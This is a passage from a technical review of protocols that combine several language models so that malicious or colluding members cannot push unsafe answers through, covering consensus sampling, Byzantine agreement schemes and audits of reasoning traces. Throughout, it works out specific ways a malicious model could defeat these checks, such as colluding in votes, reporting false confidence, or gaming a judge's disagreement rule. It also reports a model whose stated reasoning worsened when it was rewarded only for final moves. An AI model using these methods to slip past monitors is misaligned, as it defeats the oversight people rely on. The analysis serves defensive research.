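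Cui and colleagues describe a compromise between the two methods. After R failed rounds, the aggregator flips a coin to decide whether to abstain or enter the final phase. They give no results for this compromise, but its expected performance lies halfway between the two methods. For the three programs with R = 4, it would abstain 4.4% of the time and have a risk of 0.041. Using the experiment's figures for collusion, it would abstain on about 41% of requests and return an answer from an unsafe model on about 24%. A user could choose a coin with different odds, but any chance of entering the final phase leaves the gap in the proof open.

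### Excluding suspected models

Reliable Consensus Sampling also adds a feedback algorithm, which records the prompt for each returned answer and the model that gave that answer the highest probability. If an evaluation later finds the answer unsafe, the aggregator excludes that model when it handles similar prompts. Cui and colleagues compare this to quantum entanglement, in that a verdict on one model also gives information about the others, but the algorithm involves no quantum computing.

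Suppose a user of the three-program system discovers the vulnerability in C. The malicious model gave C a probability of 1, so the aggregator removes that model. Only the two safe models remain for similar requests, and the risk drops to 0.01. In the simulations, about 90% of the models that the algorithm identified as unsafe were unsafe.

The method depends on someone eventually recognising the flaw. It could work for a vulnerability that is discovered when an attacker exploits it, but a hidden message might never be found. The other 10% of exclusions also matter in a small group. If two of three models are safe and the aggregator wrongly removes one of them, only one safe model and the malicious one remain, so the safe majority is gone. With several colluders, each unsafe answer identifies only the one that gave it the highest probability, so removing them all takes several failures.

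Models must also be unable to deny or change the probabilities they reported earlier, or to impersonate one another. Cui and colleagues suggest a blockchain for this. A tamper-proof record would preserve what a model reported but would not show that the report was true.

### Scores in place of probabilities

For services that return text without probabilities, Cui and colleagues propose a practical version in which each model scores how strongly it supports each candidate. The aggregator uses these scores in place of probabilities and otherwise works the same way. The models score each other's texts but still do not interact directly. Cui and colleagues suggest that the method could also improve answers in mathematics, medicine and programming, but they report no tests of it.

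This version loses the original risk bound even before the final phase. In the original proof, the average that the aggregator divides by equals the chance that a round proposes the text, so the two cancel. This cancellation fails with scores, because a text's score need not match how often a model writes it.

Scores also depend on what a model can detect in the text. Suppose the two honest models cannot detect the vulnerability in C and give all three programs 8 out of 10, while the malicious model gives C 10 and the others 0. The aggregator would then accept C 92% of the time when a model proposes it, compared with 75% for A or B. Over four rounds, the user would receive C about 39% of the time, which is worse than picking a model at random.

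## Protocols in which models exchange answers before deciding

In consensus sampling and most voting schemes, the models don't see one another's answers, and a program that the user trusts combines their outputs. Some systems have no such program. On an open network, for example, the models may run on machines owned by different people who don't trust one another to count the votes. The models then have to exchange answers and agree on which one to return. Other systems let models exchange answers because a model may correct its own mistake after reading a better solution.

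### Agreement under a leader

Most classical agreement protocols appoint one member as leader and proceed in four steps:

1. The leader sends a signed proposal to the other members.
2. Each member checks the proposal and votes on it.
3. If the yes votes reach the quorum, the members receive proof of this and vote again to confirm that they have seen it. A second quorum makes the decision final.
4. If either vote fails, or the leader stays silent for too long, the members move on to the next leader and start again.

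With seven members, up to two of them faulty, the quorum is five. Any two groups of five share at least three members, at least one of whom is honest. An honest member never votes for two conflicting proposals, so the group can't approve both. After the second vote, enough members have a record of the decision that a new leader can't replace it.

In Castro and Liskov's replicated file system, the leader proposes only the order of requests. Every replica then computes the results itself, so one valid proposal is as good as another. But a language model that leads a group proposes the actual answer. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes two problems with this.

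A bad leader wastes a round of generation. If the leader takes a minute to write a program and the others take a minute to assess it, two bad leaders in a row delay the answer by four minutes.

A mediocre proposal can pass. Suppose seven models each vote for the leader's answer unless their own is better. With a quorum of four, the leader's answer passes even if it is only the fourth best, because the leader and the three models with worse answers all vote for it. The group then never considers the three better answers.

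A quorum of five would let only the three best answers pass, but more rounds would fail. Colluders make it much harder for an honest answer to pass. If two of the seven models vote against every honest proposal, an honest leader needs the votes of all five honest models, so only the best of their five answers can pass. With a leader picked at random, only one round in seven, on average, ends with an honest answer. A colluding leader has its own vote and its accomplice's and needs only three more, so its answer has to look better than three of the five honest ones.

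### Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance

*A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses this voting rule but gives some models more weight than others. The model that receives the user's request becomes the leader and sends its answer to the rest. Each writes its own answer and votes yes unless its own is better. The leader adds up the weights of the yes votes, including its own, and needs more than two-thirds of the total weight in both votes. The group then records the answer on a blockchain, a shared log that no member can secretly rewrite.

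The weight of a model combines its share of the group's total quality score with its share of the total trust score:

weight = α × (quality / total quality) + β × (trust / total trust), where α + β = 1

Luo and colleagues set the initial quality scores by having 15 volunteers rate ten models on memory, everyday tasks, art, reasoning and programming. Qwen 2.5 came first with an average of 88.7 out of 100, and SparkDesk V4.0 came last with 77.6. The researchers then standardised the scores, which turned a 14% difference into an almost eightfold difference in quality weight (0.206 against 0.027). They drew the trust weights from assumed normal distributions rather than measuring trust. After each round, the leader revises both scores based on the other models' answers and votes, but the paper gives no formula for this.

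Weighting votes changes which coalitions are dangerous. With equal votes, a group of ten tolerates any three faulty models. On the quality weights alone, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o together hold 38% of the vote and could block every decision, while the five lowest-rated models hold 26% and could not. This would be an improvement if high-quality models were also less likely to be malicious, but a good score for poetry or programming is weak evidence of that. The correctness proof gives every vote equal weight, so it does not settle the matter.

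A more serious problem is that the leader sets the weights that decide whether its own proposal passes. A malicious leader could give itself nearly all the weight. The other models are supposed to check the leader for malicious behaviour, but Luo and colleagues do not say how they would check its weights.

The argument for liveness is also too optimistic. Its estimate of the chance that a round fails is a/(3a + 1), the chance of picking a faulty leader, or two in seven for a group of seven. This estimate holds only if every honest leader succeeds, but in the example with two colluders and equal votes, six rounds in seven fail to deliver an honest answer. In the algorithms Luo and colleagues print in the journal version, a failed vote ends the process.

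In simulations, the researchers' protocol reached a quorum more often than Castro and Liskov's and two later ones, with less delay and more requests handled per second. But the simulated delay covers only messages over a narrow wireless channel, not the time that models take to write. "Consensus security" means the share of votes that reach the quorum, so agreement on a harmful answer counts as a success. The same 15 volunteers also rated the final answers and preferred the weighted protocol to a single model or an unprotected group. Their ratings are more relevant to a user but provide little evidence of resistance to attack.

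### DecentLLMs: parallel answers and no leader

Jo and Park avoid both problems with leaders by having the group compare all the answers at once. Their system, DecentLLMs, divides the models into workers, which write answers, and evaluators, which score them:

1. The user sends the request to all the workers, which answer in parallel without seeing each other's work.
2. Each worker sends its answer to the evaluators through a broadcast protocol that prevents it from giving different evaluators different versions.
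3. Each evaluator scores every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria: contradicting known facts, inventing facts, ignoring the instructions, departing from the context, and faulty logic. A higher score is better.
4. The evaluators exchange their scores. For each answer, every evaluator computes the geometric median of all the scores and then selects the answer with the best result.
5. The evaluators send the selected answer to the user, who accepts the one that a majority of them return.

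The evaluators all apply the same formula to the same scores, so the honest ones select the same answer. Jo and Park assume signed messages and a known limit on delays, under which 2a + 1 members are enough for agreement. They require an honest majority among the workers and among the evaluators, although their formula for the limit is slightly stricter and allows at most six faulty evaluators out of 15.

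The stricter limit mattered in one test, in which eight honest evaluators scored ten answers to a question. Jo and Park added malicious evaluators that gave full marks to a malicious worker and zero to everyone else. The system still selected a correct answer with up to six malicious evaluators, but with seven it selected the malicious worker's answer, even though eight of the 15 evaluators were honest.

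Jo and Park's published scores suggest that the geometric median partly caused the failure. With an ordinary median of the total scores, two correct answers would have tied for first place with 66 points, and the malicious answer would have had 39. An ordinary median stays within the range of the honest scores as long as most evaluators are honest, but a geometric median over five criteria can fall outside it if the honest evaluators disagree about where an answer falls short.

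The honest evaluators were not very reliable either. They ranked a wrong answer fourth out of ten, with a combined score of 83, and gave a correct one only 56. The malicious worker was easy to spot because Jo and Park simulated it by inserting advertisements and changing numbers. A plausible wrong answer could score as well as a correct one even if every evaluator were honest.

On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, DecentLLMs answered 71 correctly. Jo and Park estimated, without running the protocols, that leader-based agreement would answer 64 correctly with a two-thirds quorum and 50 with a simple majority. They assumed that the leader always proposes the lowest-ranked answer that could still pass, so the comparison exaggerates the advantage of DecentLLMs. Some of the evaluators, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, were also much stronger than the workers, and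 a user with access to them could have asked them the questions directly.

DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds to reach a decision, regardless of how many members were malicious. The simulated leader-based protocols slowed with each additional malicious member, because Jo and Park assumed the worst case, in which all malicious members lead before any honest one does. The constant time for DecentLLMs depends on how long the evaluators wait for missing answers. Jo and Park recommend a generous time limit because some models are slow, but a worker that never replies can make everyone wait for the full limit.

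### Blockchains and hashgraphs

DecentLLMs also records answers and scores on a blockchain, so that operators can later remove members with a poor record. In BlockAgents, an earlier system that Jo and Park describe, evaluators compete to assemble the next block of the log. The winner becomes the leader and defends its assessment over several rounds of debate. If a majority doesn't accept it, the group starts again with another leader. Luo and colleagues cite results in which BlockAgents kept the effect of poisoning attacks on accuracy below 3%.

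Hashgraph, which Leemon Baird published in 2016, works without a leader. Members continually pass on signed records of which messages they received and from whom. Each member can then work out how the others would vote, so nobody has to send a vote. Like a blockchain, Hashgraph can establish what each model submitted and in what order without a trusted central record keeper, so a user who has a trusted aggregator has little need for either.

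### CP-WBFT: weighting answers by confidence

Luo and colleagues give each model a weight that depends on its past performance. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents CP-WBFT, a protocol that instead weights each answer by the model's confidence in it. One of the protocol's two ways to measure confidence is to ask the model to state a number from 0 to 1 after its answer.

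The other uses the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it writes. The researchers average these over the answer, compress them to 256 values, and train a small classifier on them to predict whether the answer is correct. In tests, the classifier was right about 85% of the time on school mathematics and 93% to 95% of the time on XSTest, a benchmark of safe requests that sound dangerous.

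Each model can exchange messages with certain other models, its neighbours, and switches to a neighbour's answer if that neighbour is more confident. The group then returns the answer with the highest average confidence. The number of models that support an answer matters only in a tie. In one example, six models answered 18 to an arithmetic problem with a confidence of 0.005, and one answered 6 with a confidence of 0.656. The group returned 6, which was correct.

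The main experiment used seven models, six of which Zheng and colleagues call Byzantine, a fault rate of 85.7%. With the classifier, the group still answered every question correctly. Classical agreement protocols without signatures fail once a third of the members are faulty, so this looks like a large improvement.

But in the test of the classifier, the six "Byzantine" models were just copies of a weaker model, Llama-3-8B, the predecessor of the honest model, Llama-3.1-8B. They gave their best answers and did not distort their confidence. The researchers also selected ten questions per benchmark on which the stronger model tended to be right and the weaker one wrong. Before the exchange, one answer in seven was correct. The experiment therefore tested whether the classifier could pick out one correct answer among six unintentional mistakes. It did, which is a useful result, but ten successes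 out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%.

How the models were connected had an equally mechanical effect. All of the models ended up with the correct answer when every model was connected to every other, compared with 57% in a tree, 43% in a chain, and 29% in a star with a weak model at the centre. These shares are what would result if only the strong model's direct neighbours adopted its answer. In the chain it has two neighbours, so three of the seven models end up correct.

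The classical limit concerns whether a protocol can guarantee agreement whatever the faulty members do. Six malicious models out of seven could behave exactly as honest models would if a wrong answer were correct, even in the activations they report. The exchange would then be indistinguishable from one with six honest members. A high score against faulty models that do not use this strategy is consistent with the limit.

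CP-WBFT is weaker than an ordinary vote against a model that misreports its confidence. It averages the confidence reported for each answer and ignores the number of supporters, so one malicious model that reports 1.0 defeats six honest models that agree on an answer with a confidence of 0.99. The protocol therefore tolerates no malicious models when confidence is self-reported. Activations are harder to fake if the user runs the models, but a model on someone else's machine can submit any numbers.

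### Self-Anchored Consensus

The obvious correction is for each model to judge the others' answers itself. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, do this in a protocol called Self-Anchored Consensus:

1. Each model writes an answer and gives it a score between 0 and 1.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours and scores each answer that it receives.
3. Among the answers that score below its own, it discards the lowest, up to a maximum of F.
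4. It reads the remaining answers with their scores, and either revises its own answer or keeps it.

The models repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds. F is the largest number of faulty neighbours that any model may have, so it can be smaller than *a*, the number of faulty models in the whole group. Each model makes one call to write its first answer and two more in each round, so seven models need 49 calls for three rounds.

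Discarding answers could split the network into groups that no longer influence each other. Lee and colleagues prevent this with a condition on the connections. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of models, at least one group contains a model with r or more neighbours outside that group. The protocol requires (F + 1)-robustness, so the network must be 2-robust if F = 1. Four models can meet this condition with five connections:

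```
A --- B
|  \  |
D --- C
```

Without the diagonal between A and C, the network is a ring and fails the test. In the groups {A, B} and {C, D}, each model has only one neighbour outside its group. If all four discard that neighbour's answer, the two pairs can settle on different answers. With the diagonal, A has two neighbours outside {A, B}, so it still has an answer from C or D after discarding one. The network with the diagonal also passes for every other choice of two groups.

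Lee and colleagues derive from this condition that every answer a model keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable model, and that discarding answers never splits the network into isolated parts.

The first property depends entirely on the model's own scoring. If honest models cannot detect the vulnerability in a program, they will give the program a high score and keep it.

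The second counts connections through faulty models too. Suppose A is malicious but its answers score well. B may then discard C's answer and keep A's, and D may do the same, so neither keeps an honest model's answer. Preventing this would require (2F + 1)-robustness, which leaves an honest connection even if a model discards F honest answers and its F faulty neighbours send only false ones. With F = 1, this level of robustness requires at least five models.

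Lee and colleagues tested the protocol on four strong models, two weaker ones and one adversary that always claimed a confidence of 1.0. With every model connected to every other, the results were:

| Benchmark | Protocol | Average accuracy of the models, before → after | Accuracy of the group's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | CP-WBFT | 52.7% → 42.3% | 43.0% |
| MATH | Self-Anchored Consensus | 53.7% → 54.1% | 80.0% |
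| Commonsense | CP-WBFT | 69.0% → 14.3% | 16.7% |
| Commonsense | Self-Anchored Consensus | 69.5% → 69.5% | 83.3% |

A single lying model ruined CP-WBFT, as expected from its averaging rule. Self-Anchored Consensus held up, but the group was only about as accurate as one strong model before any exchange (81% on MATH and 83% on the commonsense questions). The protocol protected the models from the adversary but didn't improve the strong ones. The test was also fairly easy for it, because the adversary relied mainly on a confidence claim, which the protocol ignores. A persuasive wrong answer would be a harder test because it could distort the scores that the protocol uses.

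### Conformity in debates

In a multi-agent debate, models read and criticise each other's answers for several rounds before the group decides. Jo and Park note that this can improve answers and reduce disagreement, and they suggest using it to bring evaluators' scores closer together. Debate can also cause conformity, in which a model drops a correct answer because the others disagree. If seven models are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right about 97% of the time when they vote independently. If they all copy one of the models instead, the group is right only 80% of the time, but its unanimity makes the answer look more convincing than it did before the debate.

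A protocol for exchanging answers can make strong models much less accurate. In the test of CP-WBFT by Lee and colleagues, the strong models' accuracy on the commonsense questions fell from 85% to 17% because the rules required them to follow whichever neighbour reported the highest confidence.

Models that judge each other's answers for themselves do not always follow the majority. In a pilot experiment, Zheng and colleagues put one strong model in a fully connected group with six weaker ones and let them exchange answers without confidence scores. On XSTest, 27% of the answers were correct before the exchange and 74% after it, so models often switched to the better answer even when the majority was wrong. When the researchers had the models state their confidence and follow the more confident neighbour, XSTest accuracy rose only from 26% to 30%. The evidence is thin because the pilot used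 ten selected questions, but it suggests that models learned more from reading each other's reasoning than from comparing self-reported confidence.

Berdoz and colleagues cite work by Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) in which a single deceptive model cancelled these gains in groups of models that build on one another's drafts. One precaution is to record every model's answer before the exchange begins. A large shift towards one model's answer is then visible, and the aggregator can still take a vote on the original answers.

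### When honest models do not follow the protocol

Proofs about agreement protocols assume that honest members carry out every step correctly. In the number game of Berdoz and colleagues, models often failed to agree even with no adversary. The success rate across Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of 16.

Warning in the prompt that malicious members might be present lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1% of runs, even though there were no malicious members in either case. A classical protocol, by contrast, runs the same way whether or not anyone expects an attack.

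Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four malicious models to eight honest copies of Qwen3-14B. They report that even one made agreement collapse, although classical protocols can tolerate two faulty members out of nine. This happened even though the attackers could not send different messages to different members, the ability that makes the Byzantine generals problem hard. Most failed runs ran out of time, as in the runs without attackers.

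The rule that two-thirds of all members had to vote to stop contributed to this. In a group of 12 with four malicious models, all eight honest models had to vote to stop in the same round. In a group of nine with one malicious model, six of the eight honest models were enough, so the collapse there mainly reflects poor coordination among the honest models.

El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, found a similar sensitivity to wording in a different game. Four models each chose whether to cooperate, after announcing their choice in one word. Cooperation paid off only if all four took part. When the models could see only their two neighbours' announcements, and the prompt told them so, all four cooperated in 5% of rounds. When the researchers hid the same messages without mentioning it, all four cooperated every time. (The second prompt also left out the number of players,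 which may account for part of the difference.)

Honest models also differed in how they responded when one player always announced that it would cooperate and then did not. Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3 usually stopped cooperating for good, while Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3 usually kept trying, to their own detriment. GPT-4o stopped for good in every trial with four players, but in fewer than half of those with five or six. A designer could hardly predict an honest model's behavior from the instructions alone.

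By the classical definition, an honest model that departs from the protocol is faulty, so it counts toward the number of faults the group can tolerate. Suppose a group of seven can tolerate two faulty members and one is malicious. If each of the other six independently breaks the rules 10% of the time, more than two members are faulty in 11% of cases. With two malicious members, a slip by any of the other five exceeds the limit, so the guarantee doesn't apply in 41% of cases. A proof for seven members therefore gives much less assurance if the models have to interpret the rules themselves.

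The remedy is to let a conventional program carry out as many steps as possible. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tried this in a similar game, in which 15 honest copies of Llama-3.2-3B had to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. On their own, the models often failed even when the number of malicious members was within the classical limit. Anand and Pappas then added a filter that sorts the proposals and removes the *a* lowest and *a* highest before a model sees them.

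With two malicious members, the filter raised the success rate from 10% to 100% in one set of ten runs, and with four it raised the rate from 30% to 100%. The filter does not require knowing the exact number of malicious members. The models agreed in every run when it removed six values from each end, although at most four members were malicious. With no malicious members, it still raised the success rate from 60% to 100%. This is unsurprising because removing 12 of about 15 proposals leaves the models with very few values to disagree about.

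The filter also kept working when the number of malicious members exceeded the classical limit. Anand and Pappas explain that exceeding the limit only means some attack can succeed. Their attackers did not know about the filter and pushed towards the ends of the scale, where it removes values automatically. Attackers who chose values within the honest range could evade it.

The filter works because numbers have an order, so a short program can find the extremes by comparing values. Code and essays have no such order. Self-Anchored Consensus applies the same idea to text and ranks answers using scores from a language model, so the result again depends on that model's judgement.

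## Auditing reasoning traces and what it costs

A vote on answers gives full credit to a model that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. It also misses corrupted reasoning behind a correct verdict, the attack that Xu and colleagues tested. Auditing the steps of each reasoning trace can catch both problems if the errors are visible in the text.

### What the answers hide

Chess is convenient for auditing reasoning traces because a chess engine can check most of what a model writes about a position. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) first taught language models to write traces in a fixed format that gives the candidate moves, the likely continuation after each and the resulting chance of winning. They then trained the models with a reward for choosing the best move, regardless of the quality of the analysis.

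After this training, Qwen3-8B found the best move in 53% of positions, up from 21%. But the average error in its stated chances of winning rose from 0.31 to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 18% of the continuation moves it predicted matched the engine's, down from 32%. When the researchers also rewarded correct intermediate claims, the model found the best move about as often (54%), and the average error in its stated chances fell to 0.22. A user who compared only the chosen moves could not tell the two versions apart. The researchers saw the same pattern in school mathematics.

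Traces can also show where models diverge. In *Reasoning Consensus*, Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026) merge matching steps from several traces into one graph. On one tax-law question, 12 traces split 6–6 between two answers, so a tally would have shown only a tie. Between 10 and 12 of the traces stated the same starting facts, but the reasoning for the wrong answer then included a miscalculation of 28% of $33,217, which appeared in only two traces.

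The graphs mainly save time. In a study with 18 participants, people identified the key steps, including the one where two answers diverged, about as accurately with graphs (82%) as with vote tallies (82%) or debate transcripts (79%). They needed a median of 3.4 minutes per question with graphs, 5.1 with tallies and 4.4 with transcripts.

### TRUST: splitting a trace among auditors

Checking a long trace is too much work for one person, and a single model that does it may be biased or compromised. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TRUST*, divide the work among many auditors:

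1. A language model splits the trace into segments at five levels, from the overall goal down to single calculations, and records how they depend on each other.
2. It assigns each segment to a type of auditor. Programs check arithmetic and formal logic, language models check meaning and facts, and people handle ambiguous, ethical or specialised questions.
3. Several auditors, called seats, vote on each segment. Each seat first submits a cryptographic fingerprint of its vote and reveals the vote later, so nobody can copy a neighbour.
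4. A segment passes if the votes for it reach a quorum. The trace passes if enough segments do, with some counting for more than others.

In one of the researchers' examples, a company digs a third of a tunnel, then switches to equipment that raises its speed by 20% but cuts working hours to 80% of what they were. The job takes 185 days, and the question is how long it would have taken with the old equipment. Daily output after the switch is 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of the original, which gives an answer of 180 days. A program can confirm the multiplication, but a language model checks whether the 20% refers to speed per hour or per day, because that depends on what the wording means.

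Each auditor sees only the assigned segments, which makes it harder to copy the provider's model from its traces. This restriction also makes some errors harder to catch. For example, an auditor who sees only a division can't tell whether the right numbers were used.

The model that splits the trace into steps must also be trustworthy. For the tunnel problem, it was told to extract the exact text, but it reworded several passages and left out others. Auditors may therefore approve a step that the original model never wrote, and a malicious splitter could repair a flawed step before anyone saw it.

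How the traces are split appears to matter a great deal. In a test with fifteen doctoral students and ten school mathematics problems, TRUST achieved an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) of 0.89, compared with 0.77 for people alone and at most 0.50 for any single model. When the researchers split the traces at random or into fixed lengths instead, the score fell to 0.40. Ten easy problems are too few to establish how large these differences are.

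### From votes to a verdict

Huang and colleagues calculate the probability that a segment gets the correct verdict as

p = Σₘ C(k,m) ρᵐ (1 − ρ)ᵏ⁻ᵐ × Σ꜀ C(k−m,c) (1 − ε)ᶜ εᵏ⁻ᵐ⁻ᶜ

Here k is the number of seats on the segment, ρ is the probability that a seat is malicious, and ε is the probability that an honest seat makes a mistake. The outer sum covers every possible number m of malicious seats, all of which vote wrongly. The inner sum covers every number c of correct honest votes that is at least the quorum q. The formula equals the probability that at least q seats vote correctly when each seat does so with probability (1 − ρ)(1 − ε).

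With five seats, a quorum of three and an honest error rate of 10%, a sound segment passes with probability 0.991 if no seats are malicious. If each seat is malicious with probability 0.3, it votes correctly with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and the segment passes with probability 0.733.

If a trace has 20 segments and all of them must pass, a completely sound trace passes with probability 0.991²⁰ = 0.84 when every seat is honest, but only 0.733²⁰ = 0.002 when 30% of seats are malicious, so attackers could block almost every trace. TRUST therefore gives each type of segment a weight and passes the trace if the segments that pass carry at least a share β of the total weight.

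Lowering the threshold lets sound traces through again, but it also lets through traces with a bad step. The table gives the probability that a trace of 20 equally weighted segments passes:

| Segments that must pass | All steps sound, no malicious seats | All steps sound, 30% malicious | One bad step, no malicious seats | One bad step, 30% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.842 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
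| 18 | 0.999 | 0.067 | 0.989 | 0.038 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 0.349 | 1.000 | 0.262 |
| 12 | 1.000 | 0.940 | 1.000 | 0.910 |

With a threshold of 12, the audit passes 94% of sound traces despite the malicious seats, but it also passes 91% of traces with a bad step. Even if every auditor is honest and correctly rejects the bad step, the other 19 segments are enough for the trace to meet the threshold. This might be acceptable for an essay, but one bad step is enough to invalidate a proof or a dosage calculation.

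Unequal weights can help if the decisive segment carries enough weight. With β = 0.6, a segment can block the trace alone only if it holds more than 40% of the total weight. But TRUST sets weights by type of auditor, not by how much the conclusion depends on the segment. It records those dependencies but doesn't use them in the verdict formula. A stricter rule could use them to require every segment that the answer depends on to pass, while ignoring abandoned lines of reasoning.

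### How much corruption TRUST withstands

Huang and colleagues claim in their abstract that TRUST guarantees correctness with up to 30% malicious participants, but their theorem contains no such threshold. It guarantees a low failure rate only if the designer chooses seats, quorums and weights that already keep wrong verdicts rare. It also assumes that only human auditors can be malicious, setting ρ to zero for programs and language models, so the proof doesn't cover malicious models.

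Even when people fill the seats, a majority vote can tolerate few malicious ones. Huang and colleagues assume in their examples that honest people err 30% of the time and that 10% of human seats are malicious, which again gives each seat a 0.63 chance of voting correctly. If 30% were malicious, the chance would be 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The majority would then be wrong more often than right, and adding seats would make a wrong majority more likely.

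For the main experiment, the researchers took 200 traces with labelled steps and flipped up to 20% of the votes on segments:

| Votes flipped | TRUST | Majority vote of models | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.4% | 68.7% | 3.7 |
| 5% | 70.2% | 66.8% | 3.4 |
| 10% | 67.5% | 64.9% | 2.6 |
| 15% | 65.8% | 63.4% | 2.4 |
| 20% | 63.4% | 61.4% | 2.0 |

The gap between TRUST and the majority vote narrows by almost half as corruption increases in Huang and colleagues' figures, although they write that it widens. At 20% corruption, TRUST's results also varied by 3.8 points from run to run, more than the remaining gap. TRUST was somewhat more accurate than the majority vote in this test, but not more resistant to corruption. An attacker could also do more damage than these flips by concentrating on the one segment that decides the answer.

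TRUST pays human auditors for correct votes and fines them for some wrong votes. In the published example, an honest auditor earns an average of at least 3 units per segment, and one who always votes wrongly loses an average of 4. But a patient attacker who votes honestly on 99 segments and lies on the hundredth still earns an average of about 2.93 units per segment.

### Scoring steps while the model writes

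Developers can also train a model, called a process reward model, to score individual steps. Its training labels come from people who mark each step, or from sampling many continuations of a step and counting how many reach the right answer. Sampling can give a high score to a flawed step that happens to lead to correct answers.

Trained critics may not transfer well to new tasks. *VERDICT* (Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues, 2026) compared five of them on six benchmarks that require reasoning about images. Every critic made the base model worse on at least two benchmarks. DreamPRM, a process reward model, raised accuracy by 1.6 points on one benchmark and lowered it by 13 on another.

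VERDICT itself needs no training. At each step, the base model writes three candidate continuations, and three judges score each one from 0 to 1. The judges are copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model with different instructions. One checks the step against the image, one checks its logic, and one checks whether it stays on the question. The software then adjusts each judge's score partway towards the others:

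adjusted score = (average adjusted score of the other judges + λ × original score) / (1 + λ)

A judge with a higher λ changes its score less. VERDICT normally accepts a step only if the adjusted scores average more than 0.6 and differ from that average by less than 0.1 on average. Three scores of 0.7 pass, but scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9, which also average 0.7, fail because the judges disagree too much. This method raised average accuracy from 66.3% to 70.2%, compared with 68.7% for choosing the candidate with the highest plain average.

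The rule treats disagreement as a sign of a bad step, which a malicious judge can exploit. Suppose the logic judge gives 0 to a sound step that the other two score at 0.9, and 1 to a flawed step that the others score at 0.6. With the published settings, the sound step has an adjusted average of 0.61 and a spread of 0.16, so it fails. The flawed step has an average of 0.73 and a spread of 0.07, so it passes. The sound step would have had the higher median original score, 0.9 against 0.6.

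### Counting how many traces contain a step

Parulekar and colleagues use agreement between traces in place of judges. Four models each write three traces, and a larger model extracts the steps from all 12. Software groups similar steps, and a language model checks that they really are equivalent. A fact has a weight equal to the share of traces that state it. For any other step,

weight = share of traces that contain the step × average weight of its best-supported set of premises

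If 8 of 12 traces contain a step and its premises have an average weight of 0.5, the step has a weight of 0.33. The method returns the answer with the highest weight.

Across seven benchmarks, the method was right 69.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote on the same traces and 69.5% and 70.3% for two forms of debate. Out of 4,857 cases, it corrected the majority vote in 110 and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 91. The clearest gain was on tied votes, where it was right 8.6 percentage points more often than picking an answer at random. The main reason to use the method is therefore the graph it gives the reader.

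A malicious model could do better against this rule than against a vote. Weights shrink at every step, so a short argument has an advantage. Suppose one model's three traces go straight from facts that all 12 traces state to a wrong conclusion. The conclusion and the answer each appear in a quarter of the traces, so the wrong answer has a weight of 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.063. The nine honest traces reach the right answer through two inferences, but the wording varies so much that each inference appears in matching form in only three traces. The right answer has a weight of 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.035, so it loses despite its 9–3 majority. Parulekar and colleagues found that competing answers usually rest on arguments of similar length, but their models were not set up to exploit the formula.

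### Steps that every model endorses

A step can appear in every trace and still be wrong. Sinha and colleagues concede that their method accepts an error if all the judges are confidently wrong, and leave open how often this happens.

*VERIHARNESS* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at each task in APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in banking, law and consulting. When all ten attempts agreed on a value, it was wrong 34% of the time by the benchmark's grading rubric. When the attempts disagreed, at least one had the correct value in 74% of cases, but the most common value was correct in only 47%. An audit that relied on agreement would have approved the shared errors with maximum confidence. Different models may share fewer errors than repeated attempts by one model.

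VeriHarness, the system that Zhang and colleagues built in response, looks for evidence outside the attempts. It runs the same model in separate sessions with access to the task's files. One session investigates values on which the attempts differ, and another tries to disprove those on which they agree. In an illustrative case, two attempts report revenue of 100 million from a draft and a third reports 120 million from the final report, but all three give the currency as dollars. The version history shows which amount is correct. The source file shows that the currency should be euros, an answer that voting could not have produced because no attempt contained it.

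Zhang and colleagues compared VeriHarness with majority voting, several ways of having a model judge the attempts, and a verifier with the same tools but no prescribed procedure. VeriHarness chose better attempts than any of them on all five benchmarks. Its choices beat a single attempt by 4.4 points with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 4.1 points with Claude Opus 4.8, and revising the chosen attempt raised these gains to 6.2 and 6.4 points. The verifier that had the tools but no prescribed procedure achieved only about half the gain from selection.

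This method is the most convincing of the four against shared errors, but it needs something to check against, such as a spreadsheet's source data or the correct result of a calculation. The user could run tests on the function with a planted vulnerability, but a test catches the flaw only if it tries the right input. VeriHarness also uses one model throughout, so it offers no protection if that model is malicious.

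### What the reported overheads measure

The four papers report costs in different units and against different baselines:

| Method | Reported cost | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| TRUST | 30–90 seconds for each of five stages of splitting | No baseline |
| VERDICT | 3.80 times the elapsed time, run sequentially | Apparently the same model without verification |
| Reasoning Consensus | 65,100 tokens per question | 15,800 for a majority vote on the same 12 traces |
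| VeriHarness | Over $100,000 for about 26,000 attempts | No baseline |

TRUST's five stages take 2.5 to 7.5 minutes before any auditor votes, if they run one after another. Huang and colleagues suggest reducing this with smaller specialised models and ready-made templates. They also propose assigning extra auditors to each segment and counting only the first votes to arrive, but auditors who approve everything without reading are likely to be among the fastest. Huang and colleagues recognise that such auditors are a problem, because 70% to 85% of segments are correct, and propose planting segments with known errors to expose them.

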